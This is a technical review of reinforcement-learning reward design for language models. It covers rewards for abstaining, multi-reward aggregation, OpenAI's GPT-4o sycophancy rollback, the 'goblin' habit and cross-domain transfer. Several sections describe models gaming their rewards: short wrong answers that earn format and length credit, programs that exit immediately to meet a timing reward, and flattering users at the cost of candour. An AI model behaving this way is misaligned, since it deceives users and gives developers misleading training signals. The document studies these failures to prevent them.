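Common grading schemes fail to reward models for admitting uncertainty. A pass/fail grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for both an error and "I don't know". A model that is correct with probability $p$ scores $p$ on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing is better whenever $p>0$. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for abstaining.

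They propose a penalty $L$ for errors. Guessing then earns $p-(1-p)L$, which beats the zero for abstaining only if

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

Abstaining is the best choice below a confidence of $t$ when the penalty for a wrong answer is $L=t/(1-t)$. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for 75%.) The paper also recommends stating the penalty in the instructions, because the right threshold depends on how serious an error is.

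Their follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested this on four leading models from 2025 with 4,326 factual questions. In one condition, each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method beat the baseline at every penalty. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by never answering. The experiment shows that scoring can favour the more cautious method, but no model was trained on the new scores.

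### Training with a penalty for errors

Training experiments support the claim that models put less effort into qualities the reward measures poorly. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that a pass/fail reward quickly reduced abstention to almost nothing, while scoring correct answers +1, abstentions 0 and errors −1 kept it at a meaningful level. Suppose a group contains one correct answer, two errors and one abstention. With pass/fail scores, GRPO gives the abstention the same advantage as the errors, −0.58. With the three-level scores, the abstention gets +0.30 and each error gets −0.90.

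A developer can also reward abstention instead of increasing the penalty for wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the scores of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and adjusts the score $a$ for "I don't know". The confidence threshold for answering is then $(1+a)/2$. At $a=0.5$ the threshold is 75%, the same as with a penalty of 3 and no reward for abstaining. GRPO computes identical advantages for these two schemes because one is a shifted and rescaled version of the other.

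*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives abstentions the same score as correct answers. A perfect optimiser would then abstain unless it was certain. After training, however, Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a factual benchmark, and 27.5% in GPQA, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. According to the paper, this happened because keeping confident answers and abstaining on the rest requires the smallest change in behaviour. The result therefore depended on the starting model and the path of training as well as the incentives.

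Two other methods adjust the reward for abstaining to the model's estimated success rate. *TIAR* (2026) argues that scoring correct answers +1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1 fixes the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of success, however difficult the question. Its own reward for abstaining falls from 1 to −1 as the success rate rises, but abstaining and guessing are still worth the same at 50%. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, sets the base reward for abstaining at one minus the estimated success rate, which also breaks even with guessing at 50%. It then corrects this reward if the model refuses too much or too little. Both methods mainly change how strongly training influences the model on easy and difficult questions.

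Training can push a model too far toward abstaining. *KARL* (2026) finds that early in training, groups of responses containing only errors and abstentions dominate what the model learns about abstaining. The model can then end up abstaining on everything, and learning stops because all the responses in each group receive the same reward.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a penalty that is right for a rational test-taker can produce this collapse. Suppose a model can answer half of its questions with 90% reliability and the other half with 20%, and errors cost 3 points. Answering earns 0.6 on average on the easier half and −2.2 on the harder half, so the best policy is to answer only the easier half. Now suppose a single parameter $v$ controls how often the model answers any question, with probability $\sigma(v)$.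 The average gain from answering is $\bar m=-0.8$, and gradient training with a KL penalty gives

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=\sigma'(v)\big[\bar m-\beta(v-v_0)\big]$$

where $v_0$ is the starting value. At $\beta=0.01$, the two forces balance only at $v=v_0-80$, where the model practically never answers. The KL penalty gives little protection because the factor $\sigma'(v)$ shrinks its pull along with the reward's push. The average reward meanwhile rises towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. If each question had its own parameter, the model would learn to answer the easier half and skip the rest.

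GRPO adds another problem once answers become rare. If one of 16 attempts is an answer and the others abstain, the answer's advantage is +3.87 if correct and −3.87 if wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Normalisation has removed the effect of the penalty's size and moved the threshold for answering to 50%. In Che and colleagues' tests, within ten training steps a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model eventually began to recover, but this was a single run.

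One proposal is to have the model answer every question during training and report a confidence $c$. It earns one reward for correctness and another of $1-(Y-c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of this second reward is highest when $c$ equals the true chance of being correct. The developer applies a confidence threshold only when the model goes into use, and can change it without retraining. In small experiments, this method increased accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered. The proofs cover simplified models but not ordinary Transformers, which use the same parameters to decide whether to answer and to write the answer. The evidence that the method works in practice therefore comes from the experiments.

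## When a model exploits one reward at the expense of others

When a developer adds rewards together, a large enough gain on one outweighs a loss on another. The total can then rise while the model gets worse at something the developer rewards.

### How a gain pays for a loss

Suppose a user asks a model what it thinks of a flawed business plan. A candid answer scores 1.0 for correctness and 0.4 for approval, meaning how much users like it. A flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. With a weight of 1 on correctness and $w$ on approval, the totals are

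$$1.0+0.4w\quad\text{(candid)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7+0.9w\quad\text{(flattering)}$$

Flattery lowers the correctness score by 0.3 and raises the weighted approval score by $0.5w$, so the flattering answer earns a higher total reward once $w$ exceeds 0.6. This can happen even when both scores are accurate, because users may prefer the flattering answer even though it is less correct.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same accounting for any number of rewards. Exploiting reward $h$ pays if the weighted gain on it exceeds the weighted losses on all the others:

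$$w_h\,\Delta r_h\;>\;\sum_{k\ne h}w_k\,\lvert\Delta r_k\rvert$$

Even if the weight on approval stays at 0.5, the preferred answer flips when the weight on correctness drops below 0.83. Changes that are safe individually can also flip it when combined. Suppose a developer replaces the approval reward with two new signals, each with a weight of 0.35 and each scoring the flattering answer 0.5 higher. Either one alone adds 0.175 to the flattering answer's advantage, which is less than the 0.3 it loses on correctness, but together they add 0.35, which is enough to make it the preferred answer.

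When a group contains one candid and one flattering answer, GRPO's update is equally strong however close their total rewards are, so a small change in weight can reverse what the model learns. At a weight of 0.59 the update pushes the model towards candour, and at 0.61 it pushes just as strongly towards flattery.

A real model has far more than two answers to choose from, so training tends to raise whichever reward is easiest to raise. That is usually a reward for something like length, format or tone, because these are easier to improve than correctness.

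### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A deployed model seems to have gone wrong in roughly this way. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

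The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how memory was handled and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

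Before launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those that could block a launch measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the evaluation and A/B test results were good.

The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on that measure. Adding more users would have been unlikely to fix this.

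All of this is OpenAI's own early assessment, published a week after the launch, and not a controlled experiment. The company gave no reward weights and reported no runs that leave out one change at a time, so nobody outside it can tell how much the thumbs data contributed to the problem. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking one. Its list of remedies doesn't mention dropping the thumbs signal.

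### Rewards that stop being useful

Early experiments mostly dealt with flawed rewards, which are reliable only up to a point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other whether it had the same intent, such as informing or asking. When they maximised either reward alone, a separate evaluation score rose at first and then fell. They call the turning point a *proxy point*.

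When two rewards were combined, the pair of values that gave the best predicted evaluation score differed from the turning points, or proxy points, found for each reward separately, because the two rewards are correlated. A developer who tests each reward alone can therefore stop at the wrong reward values when using both.

Their best method holds each reward at its proxy point and otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to the original. The weights adjust automatically, as in *Safe RLHF*, but they can also become negative, so training pushes a reward back down if it overshoots. The method beat PPO with tuned fixed weights and stayed more stable when training ran three times as long.

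The constraint stops any reward from rising beyond its useful range, but finding that range required repeated access to the true objective. Thresholds 10% too high or too low gave worse results. These experiments used an average of other automatic text measures as a stand-in for the true objective, whereas a real assistant would require repeated ratings from people.

Ensembles are a remedy for a different problem. Their members all score the same quality, in the hope that averaging will cancel individual mistakes. If five reward models have errors with equal variance $s^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $c$, the variance of the average error is

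$$\frac{s^2(1+4c)}{5}$$

Independent errors shrink it to a fifth of the original, a correlation of 0.5 leaves 60%, and identical errors leave all of it.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared reward model ensembles with more and less varied members. The researchers pretrained five copies of a model with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about the answers of a policy trained on one of them. The researchers also used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared each pick with the starting model's summary. It preferred the pick 90% of the time for an ensemble with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% for an ensemble with a shared pretraining seed, and 85.3% for a single reward model.

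Some reward hacks persisted because every reward model in the ensemble scored them highly. When the policy was trained for helpfulness, roughly 50% of its answers were in list format, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was rewarded for summary quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was rewarded for factual consistency, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. Reward models can all make the same mistake on answers far from their training data, so agreement among them is weak evidence that an answer is good.

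(Later work has mostly tried to make ensembles cheaper. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that share most of one network, reward models with averaged parameters, and models with several expert parts. The last of these generally cost more to run.)

If developers already know which feature a reward model overvalues, they can try to remove it. *ODIN* (2024) does this for length. It trains a reward model with two outputs whose sum has to predict human preferences. An extra term in the loss pushes one output to correlate with length and the other not to:

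$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}}=\big|\rho(r^{\text{quality}},\text{length})\big|-\rho(r^{\text{length}},\text{length})$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality output. The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's $\tau$) fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy on human preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When average output length was the same, GPT-4 and a small group of human raters preferred the resulting policies to those trained with an ordinary reward model.

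Length still mattered. When raters preferred the shorter of two answers, the new reward model agreed with them only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3%. The method also works only for features that a developer has thought of and can measure, so a reward for tone or deference would need its own label.

Adding a reward to close one loophole can open another. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models that interpret images as well as text, finds that rewarding answers for containing evidence keywords can introduce new shortcuts. Larger models and rewards that take the correct answer into account reduced hacking but didn't end it.

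### When every reward is sound

More recent experiments show that adding rewards together can cause problems even if each reward measures what it should. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from a mathematics run with equal weights on correctness, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length therefore gained 0.696 together, about four times what correctness lost. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted, wrong answers. Once these filled the groups of sampled answers, the model had few correct ones to learn from.

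After training with fixed equal weights, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 55.9% to 37.5%. With the same weights but different algorithms, accuracy fell much less, to 52.5% with GDPO and 54.3% with PPO.

A model can also start to gain on some rewards at the expense of others late in training. In *What Broke & Why*, an agent was trained on the sum of five rewards, one for correctness and four for good working habits. Around step 1,302, its habits were still improving, but its accuracy had started to fall.

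Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, offer an explanation. In their model, the policy can choose an easy strategy or a hard one. The easy strategy always earns the secondary reward, and earns the main reward with probability $\eta$. The hard strategy earns the secondary reward with probability $\eta$, and the main one with probability $\eta+(1-\eta)\rho$, where $\rho$ reflects how reliably the model can do the main task. If each reward is worth one point, the easy strategy's average lead is

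$$(1+\eta)-\big(2\eta+(1-\eta)\rho\big)=(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$$

The easy strategy scores higher than the hard one unless $\eta$ or $\rho$ equals 1. At $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$, the hard strategy succeeds at the main task 91% of the time and the easy one 10% of the time, but the easy one still scores 0.09 points higher. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update then leads to the easy strategy from any starting point.

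Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. If the developer really values both rewards equally, the model has learned the better policy. If the main reward is worth $w_P$ to the developer and the secondary one $w_A$, the hard strategy is better when $\rho w_P>w_A$.

The same inequality suggests fixing this by giving the secondary reward a smaller weight in training. But $\rho$ varies from problem to problem, and GRPO cancels the weight whenever the answers in a group differ only on the secondary reward. At a success rate of 5%, two-thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer, so their answers can differ only on the secondary reward.

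To test this, Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems with a main reward for correctness. The secondary reward was either for answers shorter than 200 tokens or, as a deliberate flaw, for negative final answers, which are right for only about 5% of the problems. The table shows the share of new problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts:

| Training | 1.7B, brevity | 4B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, negative |
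|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 7.6% | 14.0% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Equal sum | 13.8% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 20.2% | 21.3% | 4.0% | 61.6% |
| Separate normalisation | 15.1% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Minimum of the two | 14.2% | 21.9% | 38.7% | 5.1% |
| Constraint | 14.0% | 22.2% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Gate on correctness | 45.3% | 58.1% | 49.4% | 63.2% |

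With the equal sum and the brevity reward, both models ended up writing about nine tokens, just enough to state a guess. The 4-billion-parameter model still scored 22%, almost three times its score before training, so a developer who compared it only with the starting model would think the run had worked.

Taking the minimum of the correctness and length rewards means that an answer gets no reward unless it is both correct and short. This seems to prevent a model from exploiting the length reward with short wrong answers. But models trained on correctness alone wrote more than 300 tokens on average, so short guesses that happened to be correct were among the few answers that got any reward.

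A weight of 0.1 protected the larger model from the flawed reward but not the smaller one. The constraint in the table, adapted from the method of Moskovitz and colleagues, didn't help in any of the four cases. This test is harsher than the original because the model can get the full brevity reward without doing any mathematics.

The models also exploited the secondary reward when writing code. When that reward was for programs that finish within three milliseconds, which no correct program could do, the models wrote programs that exit immediately. With the two rewards added at equal weight, the smaller model solved none of the test problems, compared with 32.5% after training for correctness alone.

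These secondary rewards are artificial, and the 200-token limit is tight. Liu and colleagues' models lost far less accuracy under a 4,000-token limit. The experiments show that a sum of sensible rewards can fail badly, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary training runs.

### Gates and adaptive weights

The gate was the only rule in the table that kept correctness high in all four cases. It gave 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct one, and 1 for a correct one that also met the secondary goal. With the brevity reward, the smaller model's answers were 33% shorter than after training for correctness alone, and the share of problems it solved was 2.8 percentage points lower. The larger model's answers were 44% shorter, and its share of problems solved was 5.3 points lower.

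With a gate, brevity can no longer make up for a wrong answer, but the gate is only as reliable as the reward that controls it. A program that fools its tests passes the gate and earns the secondary rewards as well. Among correct answers, a gain on one secondary reward can still offset a loss on another. A gate also needs a clear main objective with a usable threshold, which is hard to define in open-ended conversation.

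Li and colleagues propose a way to choose the main reward automatically. They train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and pick the reward whose copy has drifted least, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that shortcuts tend to be far from the model's usual behaviour. In their tests, the copy trained on the secondary reward drifted 2.8 to 23 times as far as the one trained on correctness. They acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee a good reward. A reward that the model never earns would cause no drift, so this procedure would choose it.

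Yuan and colleagues keep the weighted sum of rewards but change the weights during training. Each reward's weight depends on the product of three factors: how far its average lags behind the others, how much it varies relative to its average, and whether it has stopped improving. Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 60.7% accuracy with this method, compared with 37.5% with fixed equal weights and 45.9% with fixed weights that favoured correctness two to one over each of the other rewards.

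However, the adaptive method's format compliance was 70.2%, compared with 94.4% for fixed equal weights. The fixed weights also had a higher unweighted average across accuracy, format and length, at 75.4 compared with 66.8. The adaptive method is better only if accuracy matters more than the equal starting weights implied, as it surely does in mathematics.

Its second factor also gives more weight to rewards the model rarely earns. For a pass/fail reward with success rate $p$, the standard deviation divided by the mean is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 1 at a success rate of 50% and 4.4 at 5%. A reward that the model can't learn to earn would therefore gain weight. Yuan and colleagues point out that adapting the weights doesn't check the rewards themselves, so any bias in a reward model remains.

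### Habits that spread to other prompts

Developers often apply a reward only to the prompts it suits, but the habits a model learns from it can appear in answers to other prompts. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

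ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

That reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as creature words became more common with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. All the prompts update the same parameters, and many of the other rewards did not discourage creature words. For example, a verifier that checks a final answer gives the same score whether or not the response mentions a goblin.

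The habit of using creature words also spread through reused training data. Developers often reuse answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning for later supervised training, so turning off a reward doesn't remove its effects from answers they have already saved. GPT-5.5 used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI found many of these words in its supervised training data.

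This is good evidence of spread, but the Nerdy reward's exact contribution is uncertain because there was no control run without it. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI's coding product, Codex, needed an instruction to avoid creature words.

A word filter works against overuse of a particular word, but it would do less about a change in the model's general character. According to Qureshi's summary of a podcast, the researcher Owain Evans suggests that fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's idea of the character it is playing, even when every training example looks harmless. If he is right, checking examples one by one isn't enough. His hypothesis is about fine-tuning in general, though, and the goblin habit isn't evidence that a reward changed anything deeper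 than style.

### Watching each reward separately

The easiest precaution is to plot each reward separately. In the mathematics run Yuan and colleagues describe, the total reward looked excellent while accuracy collapsed. A separate curve for correctness would have shown the problem within five steps, early enough to stop the run and return to a saved checkpoint.

A developer can get an even earlier warning from the correlation between each reward and the final advantage within a batch, because this correlation can turn negative before the reward's average starts to fall. In the business-plan example, correctness becomes negatively correlated with the advantage once the weight on approval passes 0.6.

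Separate reward curves can't reveal damage to a quality that nobody scores, such as candour in the GPT-4o update. They can also mislead when the model hacks one of the rewards, because that reward's curve goes up. To catch these problems, developers need measures that aren't used in training and people who read the answers. The goblin audit worked because employees and users had already noticed the strange words, so OpenAI knew what to search for.

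## What training in one domain does to performance in others

ChatGPT's creature words spread to prompts that the Nerdy reward never scored, and skills can spread in the same way. *Transfer* is a change in one domain's performance caused by training in another. To measure it, researchers train a model on domain $d$ and compare its scores in domain $e$ before and after:

$$T_{d\to e}=J_e(\theta_d)-J_e(\theta_0)$$

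Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $\theta_d$ is the trained model, and $J_e$ is the average score in domain $e$. The result depends on the starting model as well as the training. If the starting model scores badly for a trivial reason, such as failing to stop after its answer, almost any training can appear to produce strong positive transfer.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

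A model trained on mathematics and a model trained on conversation usually differ in both their prompts and their rewards. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. Their main runs all started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used PPO on 5,000 prompts for 60 iterations. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions (mostly in science and engineering), chat requests, or an even mix of chat with one of the other two:

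| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
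| Web and chat | Verifier for web, reward model for chat | 77.6 | 11.4 | 81.1 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
| Mathematics and chat | Verifier for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mathematics and chat | Reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

All figures are percentages. The AIME score is an average over three years' exams. HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. For AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a language model compares each answer with one from a version of GPT-4, and the score is a win rate.

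Mathematics scores hardly depended on either choice. MATH-500 scores ended between 77.6% and 81.0% in all eight runs, a range of 17 problems out of 500. Even two runs that differed only in random seed ended two points apart. Training on chat prompts, only 4.4% of which concerned mathematics or statistics, raised MATH-500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics prompts with a verifier. Training with the verifier still gave slightly higher scores on the harder AIME problems.

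Conversational performance depended on both the training prompts and the reward. Replacing the verifier with a reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the model was trained on web prompts, but only 4.4 when it was trained on mathematics prompts. Unlike a verifier, a reward model can score two correct answers differently, but answers to a competition problem have less room to differ in useful ways than answers to an open question. More verifiable data didn't make up for the verifier's inability to distinguish correct answers, as General-Reasoner-4B, trained from the same base with a verifier on 46 times as many web prompts, won only 30.3% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons.

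Still, mathematics training improved the model's conversation scores here. Its win rate rose from 4.3% to 29.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 26.5% to 64.2% on Arena-Hard. Some of this gain probably came simply from fewer answers reaching the length limit of 4,096 tokens. On Arena-Hard, the share that did fell from 25.6% before training to 3.2% after mathematics training with a verifier.

When a reward model scored both the mathematics and chat halves of the training mix, AlpacaEval 2 reached 54.0%, compared with 46.5% when training also used a verifier. Yin and colleagues attribute the gap to the verifier, but it could also come from dividing the reward model's scores by 20, since they report no other divisor. They did this in the two runs that used both kinds of reward, and it acted as a weight on chat because PPO, unlike GRPO, doesn't normalise each prompt's rewards.

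They also trained on the domains in sequence. Mathematics with a verifier followed by chat with a reward model gave 83.2% on MATH-500, the highest score of any run, and 48.8% on AlpacaEval 2. The reverse order gave 80.4% and 52.2%. In that order, the mathematics stage lowered AlpacaEval 2 by nine points from the 61.2% that chat training had reached, but Arena-Hard rose slightly, from 79.4% to 80.2%. It is therefore unclear whether conversation in general got worse. (These runs had twice as much training as the ones in the table.)

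The conversation results also held for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and a second judge ranked the models it compared in the same order. The mathematics results generalized less well. Llama's MATH-500 score was 43.6% before training and between 42.6% and 47.8% after, so large gains from almost any training may be partly due to Qwen's base models.

### Five domains from one starting point

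*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) also begins with Qwen3-4B-Base, but adds supervised training on 14 million examples before any reinforcement learning. This stage alone raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 9.7% to 56.0%. From the resulting checkpoint, the researchers trained five specialists with GRPO and verifiable rewards, for 400 steps each. They also merged the specialists into one model and, separately, trained a model on all five domains together:

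| Benchmark | Start | Maths | Coding | Science | Instructions | Agent | Merged | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.0 | 77.7 | 61.6 | 64.7 | 67.8 | 57.6 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.3 | 70.4 | 55.2 | 56.4 | 60.5 | 54.6 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 65.0 | 57.7 | 60.8 | 63.0 | 63.3 | 63.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 52.0 | 54.6 | 58.9 | 53.1 | 53.1 | 54.3 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
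| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.8 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| GPQA | 42.7 | 58.5 | 46.6 | 53.8 | 49.6 | 46.1 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
| IFEval | 79.5 | 80.6 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 90.9 | 81.3 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| IFBench | 38.4 | 40.1 | 39.5 | 40.1 | 59.5 | 40.8 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| BFCL v3 | 50.1 | 50.3 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 50.6 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 60.7 |

LiveCodeBench tests programming, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA stand for science, IFBench tests instruction following, and BFCL tests tool use.

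Training in one domain rarely lowered scores in others. Of the table's 36 scores for specialists outside their own domain, 33 were higher than before training, and the largest loss was 0.7 points, on IFEval after coding training. But most of these gains were small compared with those from direct training. Mathematics training raised AIME 2024 by 21.6 points and tool use by 0.3, while agent training raised tool use by 9.1.

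Most of the large transfers were between tasks that require long reasoning. The mathematics specialist beat the science specialist on GPQA. The researchers suggest that the two science benchmarks depend more on logic and calculation than on scientific knowledge. If so, mathematics and science share intermediate steps, such as working through cases or checking a calculation, and rewarding correct mathematics reinforces steps that also help with science.

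Comparisons of the models' weights fit this explanation. Reinforcement learning changed about 30% of the weights. The overlap between two specialists is the number of weights that changed in both divided by the number that changed in at least one. In a middle layer, this overlap was about 0.46, compared with 0.18 for random sets of the same size. Where both specialists had changed a weight, the changes tended to point in similar directions, especially among mathematics, coding and science. The overlap alone is weaker evidence than the similar directions, because some weights may change easily in any kind of training.

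Instruction-following training raised AIME 2024 scores by 11.8 points, more than coding or science training did. Shared reasoning doesn't obviously explain this gain, since the reward came from programs that checked word counts, keywords and formatting. The model may have become better at keeping track of requirements or finishing its answers properly, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

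Reasoning skills learned in other domains may help with tool use only once a model can call tools properly. None of the other four kinds of training improved tool use by more than 0.6 points, since their answers involved no tool calls. But merging the agent specialist with the coding specialist raised its BFCL score from 59.1% to 62.3%, and merging it with the mathematics specialist raised it to 61.5%. These gains of two or three points come from single evaluations, so they are suggestive at best.

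### Mixing compared with merging

Mixed RL scored nearly the same as training five specialists separately and merging them by distillation, averaging 61.2 over the nine benchmarks compared with 61.6. The starting checkpoint averaged 48.0, and the best method of merging the specialists' parameters directly averaged 61.0. Mixed training took 10,051 GPU hours, which was 58.3% of the 17,230 hours used for the specialists and distillation together, and 63.7% of the hours used for the specialists alone.

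Mixing had a clearer advantage when training was short. Merging five specialists trained for 200 steps each gave an average score of 57.0, while 1,000 steps of mixed training gave 61.2. The mixed model scored slightly higher on tool use than the agent specialist, although tool-use prompts made up only 12% of the combined data. If the batches followed the sizes of the datasets, the mixed model was trained on about 15,000 tool-use prompts, compared with 51,000 for the specialist.

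The average gain on AIME 2025 hides losses on some problems. The mixed model had a higher success rate than the mathematics specialist on 12 of the 30 problems and a lower one on nine. (The paper's text gives 16 and 11, but its problem-by-problem results don't match those numbers.) Without four of the problems, mixing would have lowered the average score instead of raising it.

Mixing also seems to have harmed an ability that no reward measured. The researchers showed each model its own written reasoning, without the final answer, and asked whether the reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model's average score on this task was 83.3 across four benchmarks. The agent specialist reached 91.1 and the merged models stayed above 80, but the mixed model fell to 58.1. When the models judged only final answers, the mixed model scored 73.9, slightly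 above the starting model's 71.8.

The size of the actual decline in ability is uncertain because the researchers tried only one prompt for this test. They also counted any judgement without a readable verdict as a rejection, so a model that stopped writing its verdict in the required form would look like a poor judge.

### Gains and losses from the answer format

Much larger losses appear in a study of mathematics, code and puzzles by Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), *Can One Domain Help Others?*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on each domain alone and on every combination. The mathematics data included Countdown, and the puzzles included Knights and Knaves, in which the solver has to work out who is lying. These are the average scores for the base model:

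| Training | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles | All seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 | 31.5 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 | 45.1 |
| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 | 35.8 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 | 50.7 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 | 48.9 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 | 48.4 |
| Code and puzzles | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 | 50.9 |
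| All three | 49.8 | 73.6 | 49.7 | 56.6 |

Training on mathematics alone improved performance on puzzles, and training on puzzles alone improved mathematics. Training on code made mathematics worse, and combining mathematics with puzzles cut the code score from 67.5 to 44.9. Training on mathematics, code and puzzles together gave the best overall average, but every added domain lowered the puzzle score from its peak of 62.0.

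That score of 44.9 is the average of two benchmark scores. HumanEval fell from 70.1% to 25.0%, while MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, stayed at 64.8%. Training on a single mathematics dataset, DeepScaleR, instead raised HumanEval to 82.0% and lowered MBPP to 39.2%. It is hard to see how a change in programming skill could explain both patterns.

The format of the answers is a more likely cause. If a fraction $f$ of answers has a form that the grading program can process, and a fraction $q$ of those is correct, the score is

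$$J=f\,q$$

Training in another domain can change how often the grader can process a model's answers without changing how often the model solves the problems. For example, if the model could still solve 70% of the HumanEval problems, a score of 25% would mean that the grader could process only 36% of its programs. Li, Pan and colleagues found that code training led the base model to write mathematics answers in forms from which the grader couldn't extract a result.

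Scores also depended on the template, the fixed text that surrounds each question. After training on Knights and Knaves, the instruction-tuned version of the model scored 73.2% on MATH-500 with the training template and 1.8% with Qwen's standard one. After the same training, the base model scored 51.8% on MBPP with the training template, apparently a loss of 13 points. With Qwen's template it scored 64.4%, almost the same as before training.

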